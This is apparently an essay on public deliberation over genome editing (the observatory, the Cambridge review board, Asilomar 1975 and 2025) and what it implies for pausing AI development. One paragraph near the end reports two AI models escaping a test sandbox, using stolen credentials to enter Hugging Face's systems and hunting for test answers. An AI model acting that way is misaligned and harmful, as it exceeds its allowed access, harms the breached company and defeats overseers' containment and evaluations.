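The observatory ran the fourth international summit itself, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in May 2025. Attendance was free, and ASU (2025) listed Church and the president of the US National Academy of Medicine, Victor Dzau, among the speakers. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Fourth International Summit on Genome Editing Emphasizes Ethical and Societal Concerns* reports that scientific talks were in the minority, on panels that also included lawyers, religious thinkers and campaigners. Most speakers who specifically discussed heritable editing concentrated on its social and eugenic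 consequences. The Center, an advocacy group that opposes heritable editing and took part in the summit, welcomed this emphasis. Someone who hopes to use the technique to spare a child from disease might think it narrowed the debate in another way. The essays the observatory commissioned beforehand were more mixed. *Introducing Perspectives*, by Moses, Hurlbut and colleagues, describes some contributors as firmly opposed to heritable editing and others as mainly concerned with giving more people access to genome editing.

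At the end the organisers called for a Charter on Emerging Technologies and Human Dignity. The *Global Observatory for Genome Editing Summit Statement* (2025) offers four principles for drafting it:

- begin with human dignity and the common good;
- reconsider how innovation distributes benefits and risks;
- expand the range of questions;
- reimagine the limits of research.

These are close to the themes of *CRISPR Democracy* ten years earlier, and they are too general to tell a regulator what to do.

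By late 2026 there was no public sign that the charter had moved beyond a proposal, or that any government, regulator or funder had changed a decision because of the observatory. Most of the observatory's visible work has been holding discussions, the third of the jobs that Saha and colleagues gave it. It has brought together people who seldom meet, including some of the scientists whose institutions it criticises. It is hard to tell from outside whether these discussions changed anyone's mind.

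South Africa's national research ethics council included a section on heritable genome editing in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected and asked for wider consultation. A national dialogue followed in Pretoria in October 2026. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) describes the question as in what circumstances, "if any," the country should allow the practice, so refusal is among the options. The observatory had no evident part in these events. The objections had an effect because an official body had issued a specific text that it could withdraw.

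### A citizens' board with a decision to make

The best early test of wider participation took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, at the height of the recombinant DNA dispute. In 1976 Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory. Some of the university's biologists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings. The city council asked for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 experiments, later extended it, and had the city manager appoint the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. None of the board's eight members did recombinant DNA research. They included a nurse, a physician, a structural engineer and a community activist, and the chair was Daniel Hayes, a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business.

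For about four months the board questioned scientists on both sides, visited laboratories and staged a mock trial between opposing experts. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended that the research go ahead, with stricter safeguards than the NIH required. For example, the NIH allowed some experiments to combine P3 with the ordinary EK1 strain, but the board wanted at least EK2 for all P3 work. It also wanted institutions to monitor whether engineered bacteria were surviving in laboratory workers' intestines. The council turned the recommendations into law that February.

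The board did not panic or ban the work, and its conditions were technically specific. This is good evidence that lay people can understand the science, contrary to what Berg and others feared about lay members of the NIH committee.

But the board succeeded with a narrow question. The city had asked whether the research threatened public health, and the members acknowledged in their report that the larger social and ethical issues were outside their task. The Cambridge case therefore supports the critics' claim that ordinary people should take part in decisions, but it provides little evidence for their claim that the agenda should be wide. It was also fairly obvious whom the board should represent, since the laboratory would be in one city with its own elected council.

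### Three hundred people and 27 entreaties

The fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology", tried a much wider agenda, with five themes:

- pathogen research and biological weapons;
- AI and biotechnology;
- synthetic cells, including "mirror life" built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules;
- the use of engineered organisms outside conventional containment;
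- the framing of biotechnology's future.

Cernea Clark explains that each of the meeting's 27 entreaties had to meet a 10 per cent threshold, which meant that at least 30 participants had to write or endorse it. An entreaty could therefore appear under the meeting's name even if nine in ten participants had not supported it.

The participants were also less varied than their range of professions suggests. *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"* (Kosmehl, 2025) reports that most worked in biotechnology, largely in the United States, and that participants from the global South did not help organise the working groups. Some sessions on public trust turned into discussions of how to lobby ministers with success stories. When one person proposed refusing money from the Pentagon's research agency, the others laughed politely, and someone replied that they would have no projects left. Kosmehl works for Save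 Our Seeds, which campaigns for strict regulation of modified crops, and she went expecting a reckoning with the past. But friendlier attendees shared some of her concerns. The entreaty *On Trust* (Kong, 2025) describes the participants as a "collective bubble", and an account from NC State University calls for public engagement that goes beyond public relations and makes room for dissent.

Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, drew the contrast between the promises of the 1975 meeting and the requests of the 2025 meeting in August 2026 on her blog Making Science Public. She used speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin developed to explain how people do things by speaking. In John Searle's refinement of Austin's categories, the scientists of 1975 issued a "commissive", which binds the speaker, and the NIH converted it into a "declaration", which changes the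 rules because an authority has made it. The 2025 entreaties are "directives", which do not bind the people who sign them.

Nerlich adds that spreading responsibility across 27 separate documents makes it hard to hold the signatories to account. She sees little change in the public's position as an audience, since it did not have much say in either year over what responsibility should mean or whether to withhold consent.

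Nerlich's distinction is helpful, but requests can work too. The 1974 letter contained several, and the NIH advisory committee and the Asilomar conference followed. It made a specific request to a particular agency, and it came from people who had already stopped some of their own experiments. An entreaty like that might have done better than one addressed to the field in general.

### Power, speed and the right to speak for humanity

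The observatory's founders intended it to have no power to decide anything, which is also the obvious objection to it. They wanted to improve the debate that experts and legislators draw on, and to leave decisions to democratic institutions. The *Scientific American* article, for instance, urges the US Senate to take up the subject, and objects that the American ban on clinical germline editing rests on a rider to a spending bill that Congress must renew every year. This division of labour is sensible only if somebody is waiting for the results. The Cambridge board had a city council waiting for its report, but the observatory has no equivalent, so its discussions can be excellent and still make no difference.

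Deliberation is also slow. In *Three Venues for Discussing Human Gene Editing*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Peter Mills of Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics recalls the worry that events would overtake research, public debate and the drafting of rules. He Jiankui made his announcement within months. Saha and colleagues reply that people should reject the assumption of a race towards fixed goals. The *Scientific American* article argues that deliberation "can afford to be as slow as it needs to be", but this is true only while a halt holds. In *Germline genome editing*, Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021) doubt that either a moratorium or conventional law would achieve its purpose. They would rather have researchers, clinicians and others directly involved develop an "informed adaptive consensus", which is much closer to the Asilomar model.

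Official bodies have also been slow. The WHO published a governance framework for genome editing in 2021 and recommended a review after three years, but no review had appeared by the end of 2025, according to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*.

Saha and colleagues accuse national and disciplinary experts of speaking for humanity without any right to, and call such groups "culturally parochial by definition". The charge could also apply to the observatory, since scholars at three American universities direct it and choose whom to invite. They answer that it doesn't claim to represent anyone and exists to bring in perspectives that others have missed. Hurlbut and colleagues also admit that internationalism can become a form of imperialism if nobody confronts imbalances of power. Schutz (2025), in *Cosmopolitan bioethics under pressure*, thinks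 these inequalities still shape the field. After the 2025 summit, Schutz asked for more honest engagement with practical needs and competing moral convictions.

Citizens' assemblies are another approach. Ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence and make recommendations. *Malleable Morality* describes an Australian citizens' jury on genome editing that led to plans for a global assembly. Randomly selected participants are more likely to resemble the public than invited ones, though someone still has to choose the questions and the witnesses.

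Refusing to speak for anyone does not fully solve the problem, because the critics also want research to wait. In *Editing the Human Genome*, Erler responds to the bioethicist Françoise Baylis, a co-author of the companion papers, by arguing that requiring consensus gives opponents a "naysayer's veto". People who see heritable editing as eugenics may never be able to drop their objection with integrity, so a minority could block it indefinitely. Hurlbut and colleagues partly avoid this by seeking agreement on the questions before any verdict on the technology. But Saha and colleagues add that consensus might mean slowing or stopping some research until "sufficiently cosmopolitan forums" have debated those questions, and they do not explain who would decide when a forum is cosmopolitan enough.

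## What the critique says about an AI "Asilomar moment"

An AI "Asilomar moment" is a hoped-for moment when AI developers jointly slow down and agree on safety rules. *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*, in Harvard International Review, likens the moral struggles of Berg and his colleagues to those of AI's supporters and opponents today. The comparison came up again in October 2026, a few weeks after the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

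In Newsday's *Musings* (2026), the reader Michael Hadjiargyrou asked AI companies and scientists to organise a meeting like the one in 1975 and model their rules on its principles. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, asked on American public radio whether AI leaders could do the same. Fountain called the obstacle a collective action problem, because nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. The programme *Here & Now* took up the comparison the next day, in KASU's *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026).

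Hadjiargyrou's letter is a good example of Asilomar-in-memory. It credits the conference with safety principles, many of them still in place, although by 2015 the containment rules placed few constraints on research. It also leaves everything to developers, from calling the meeting to writing the rules, which is what the STS critics object to.

AI researchers have already met at Asilomar. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, invited leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs there for two and a half days, along with some economists, lawyers, ethicists and philosophers. They produced 23 voluntary principles. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the institute published an open letter that cited these principles and called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than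 30,000 people signed it.

### Blue and Hogan on the principles and the pause letter

*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) applies the work of Hurlbut, Jasanoff and others to both documents. It argues that the institute used the Asilomar format to set the agenda, limit who took part and strengthen industry's control over AI policy.

Critics object that the Asilomar AI Principles take the arrival of superintelligence for granted and present AI as good for everyone if people govern it properly, which leaves little room to ask whether anyone should build it. They also find the principles vague. One calls for a "constructive and healthy" exchange between researchers and policymakers, but a regulator sometimes has to fight the industry it regulates. Another covers the personal data that people generate but not the data that companies collect about them.

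Blue and Hogan attribute this agenda to longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority now. Their account of it is unreliable, because they wrongly credit the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the idea of effective altruism and wrongly define effective altruism as a belief in creating wealth. But their objection doesn't depend on what the organisers believed, because the organisers had still chosen the questions before anyone else could.

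Of the criticisms of the 1975 meeting, the one about participation applies most directly to AI. The institute published the talks and the principles, but people outside the meeting could not change what it discussed. Blue and Hogan list researchers who were missing, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble, who are known for work on racism and other harms in existing computer systems. They also object to the 2023 letter's hope that a pause would give society "a chance to adapt", because people who can only adapt to a technology do not help shape it. Hurlbut makes the same complaint about the idea that law lags behind science.

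Their charge of industry control fits the 2017 meeting better than the 2023 letter. In 1975 most of the participants were publicly funded scientists, while many of those who shaped the AI principles had money in the technology. The letter's signatories, however, asked companies to stop their most valuable work, a request the companies largely ignored, according to Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence*. They also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly, and wrote that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. Blue and Hogan themselves describe a pause as contrary to the industry's profit motive. The part of the charge that still applies is the argument, made by Gebru and three colleagues as soon as the letter appeared, that exaggerating the power of AI draws attention away from the responsibility of the companies selling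 it.

Blue and Hogan's criticisms are also in tension, because they fault the biologists for keeping to hazards they understood and the AI researchers for going beyond them. The 2017 programme had sessions on jobs, law and ethics, so its agenda was wider than the one in 1975, but a wider agenda evidently does not answer their critique if the same kind of people still choose it.

### Three histories of self-policing

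In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser argue that experts policing themselves is never enough to earn public trust. They compare recombinant DNA with nuclear physics and the lie detector.

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Many refused because they wanted credit for their discoveries, so he proposed that journals register papers but hold back the dangerous ones, and some journals did. In the Soviet Union, Igor Kurchatov noticed that papers on fission were disappearing from *Physical Review*, took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed Moscow harder to act. After the war the US government imposed secrecy by law, which was undemocratic in its own way because officials used it to silence critics as well as to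 protect weapons designs.

Aidinoff and Kaiser regard the scientists' efforts on recombinant DNA as a small part of a longer negotiation. They list six cities besides Cambridge, including Ann Arbor, Princeton and San Diego, where civic groups worked out local rules rather than simply adopting the federal ones. They wrongly say that the 1975 conference recommended extending the moratorium. It recommended that most research resume, but the error makes little difference to their argument.

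The lie detector is the least familiar case and probably the most useful for AI. John Larson, a police officer and physiology student, developed it in the 1920s. Judges mostly kept the results out of court because scientists did not generally accept the method. Employers had no such rule, and a federal report in 1983 estimated that testers outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year for hiring. Aidinoff and Kaiser see a similar pattern in facial recognition. Almost all of the nearly 200 algorithms tested by a US standards agency had large demographic disparities, with false matches a hundred times more frequent for West African men than for Eastern European men. American police can still buy such systems without regulation.

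Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha worry that scientists have too much authority over public questions. In the case of the lie detector, scientists were right but had too little authority. An AI meeting could fail in the same way, by reaching sensible conclusions that don't bind the people who sell or use AI.

### Who would end the restraint

Unlike the 2017 principles and the 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists supporters as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, along with evangelical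 leaders, an AI adviser to the pope and the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, later put the total at over 50,000 and called it the broadest group to sign an open letter about AI safety.

The other document is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of the leading AI companies. It had 1,134 signatories when it appeared on 28 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They were worried about AI systems taking over the research that produces their successors, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers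 across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause" but do want to be able to pause later.

| Document | Who drafted it | Risks named | Who should act | Who decides when restraint ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI principles, 2017 | Future of Life Institute and its invited participants | Profound change from advanced AI; misuse of personal data | Researchers and companies that sign | No halt, so nothing to end |
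| Pause letter, 2023 | Future of Life Institute | "Profound risks to society and humanity" | AI companies, or governments if companies fail to act | Six months, during which companies and experts write safety rules |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Future of Life Institute | In the announcement: job losses, lost liberties, loss of control, national security, extinction | Unstated, though a prohibition implies governments | Scientists and the public, by no stated procedure |
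| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | No named author; OpenAI helped with the wording | AI progress outrunning human understanding and control | US government, through an international effort | Unstated |

The 2025 statement comes closest to what Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha want. Its two conditions are separate, so the public could refuse a superintelligence that scientists had declared safe. But one supporter, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, described it as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which leaves out the public's power to refuse.

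The institute also did not explain how anyone would know that the public had agreed. Alongside the statement, it released a poll of American adults in which 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That does not follow, because a person can reject unregulated development and still accept a regulated race, or have no opinion. The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said that developers had never asked humanity for permission and "We did". But the institute had asked only American adults, and it had picked the questions. The observatory's founders saw the same weakness in ordinary public consultations.

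The framing argument applies more strongly to *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the document's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories mention society at large among those who may need more time, but they ask the government to work out how to control the speed of automated AI research. They don't ask whether companies should automate that research, or who should own the proceeds. If officials build the tools and negotiate the treaties on those terms, the developers will have settled the main question before any wider debate begins.

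### Berg's warning about corporate science

Berg doubted that his model could work in an industry. Blue and Hogan quote his 2008 advice that publicly funded scientists should join with the wider public as early as possible to decide how to regulate a new technology. He wrote that "it will simply be too late" once corporate scientists start to dominate the research.

Company researchers now dominate frontier AI, so by Berg's test the time for an AI Asilomar has passed. *Pacing the Frontier* partly concedes this when it says that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios describes a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down together, but any company that slows down alone risks losing to the others. The biologists who stopped their experiments in 1974 risked losing credit for being first to a discovery. In the case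 of AI, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had been heading for potentially record-breaking stock market flotations, though OpenAI had postponed its own beyond 2026, and that the White House did not want to lose its lead over China.

The biologists also had the NIH, which could turn their promises into conditions of funding. No single funder has that power over AI companies, but the US government can restrain them quickly in other ways. Nolan reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks in the summer of 2026, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of a model after officials examined its capabilities. He adds that the administration was doing this with few rules and little transparency, which is closer to the nuclear secrecy that Aidinoff and Kaiser warn about than to anything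 the STS critics have recommended.

Berg's warning is therefore a good argument against leaving AI safety to a meeting of developers, but not against restraint imposed from outside the companies.

### Whether extinction is a distraction

Berg and Baltimore thought the 1975 meeting succeeded because it kept to questions that experiments could answer. The AI documents mostly deal with questions that can't be settled this way. Blue and Hogan contrast the biologists' laboratory hazards with what they call doomsday speculation about unknown future dangers. They think this speculation distracts people from documented harms such as surveillance, racism, poor working conditions, environmental damage and the concentration of corporate power.

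Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, answered this charge in 2023, when his organisation published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk. TIME reported that he listed bias and misinformation among other urgent risks and said societies can manage several at once. Blue and Hogan do not measure whether concern about extinction has reduced work on anything else, so the distraction is a hypothesis, though it may be true of particular politicians or newspapers. The 2025 announcement, at least, lists job losses and civil liberties alongside extinction, while *Pacing the Frontier* mentions none of the harms on Blue and Hogan's list.

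Events have also weakened the contrast between present harms and remote future ones. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. They used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet and then stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. AI developers have therefore already had the kind of escape that the biologists of 1975 planned for but never saw. Investigators can now study loss of control in actual cases, although this does not show that AI will cause human extinction.

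The criticism of the 2023 letter now looks dated. Gebru and her colleagues objected to phrases such as "human-competitive intelligence" because they thought these oversold the technology. By 2026 an Anthropic model had found security flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Many people who build these systems consider the danger urgent. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that humanity must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive.

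Experts can be right about the danger and still have no special authority over the response. How likely a model is to escape is a technical question, but researchers at AI companies are no better placed than anyone else to judge how much of that risk people should accept in return for faster medical research.

### Seeking a halt through a legislature

People who want a pause can answer the complaint that experts are deciding alone by pointing out that wide deliberation takes time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 and that companies must slow down so that work on the risks can keep up. The observatory took more than two years to go from a proposal in *Nature* to its first meeting. At that speed, a debate about AI would fall several generations of models behind. A temporary halt could therefore help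 the critics' cause, and Jasanoff and Hurlbut asked for one in germline research so that discussion could go at its own pace.

Another reply is that expert warnings can start a public debate. Tegmark said this was one purpose of the 2023 letter. A week after *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, the US congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it and asked for "clear, mandatory rules", which is more than the signatories had requested (Gottheimer, 2026). Hurlbut would recognise the pattern, since the public and its representatives are again waiting for scientists to tell them when to react. But somebody has to notice a technical danger first, and it will often be a technical expert. In the 1970s the Cambridge city council also responded to a warning from biologists, but it asked a board of outsiders to recommend rules and then voted on them itself.

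Congress could do something similar on a larger scale. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a November article in *Reason* magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. If it did, elected politicians would set the terms of the pause and could amend or repeal them, and the companies would have to argue their case in public like everyone else.

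A reader could accept every argument in *CRISPR Democracy* and still either support or oppose this bill. The critique is mainly about who decides and whether they may ask more questions than the developers would like, and much less about whether to pause. An act of Congress would still leave part of the critics' complaint unanswered, because people in other countries would live with the consequences of American AI policy without a vote on it.
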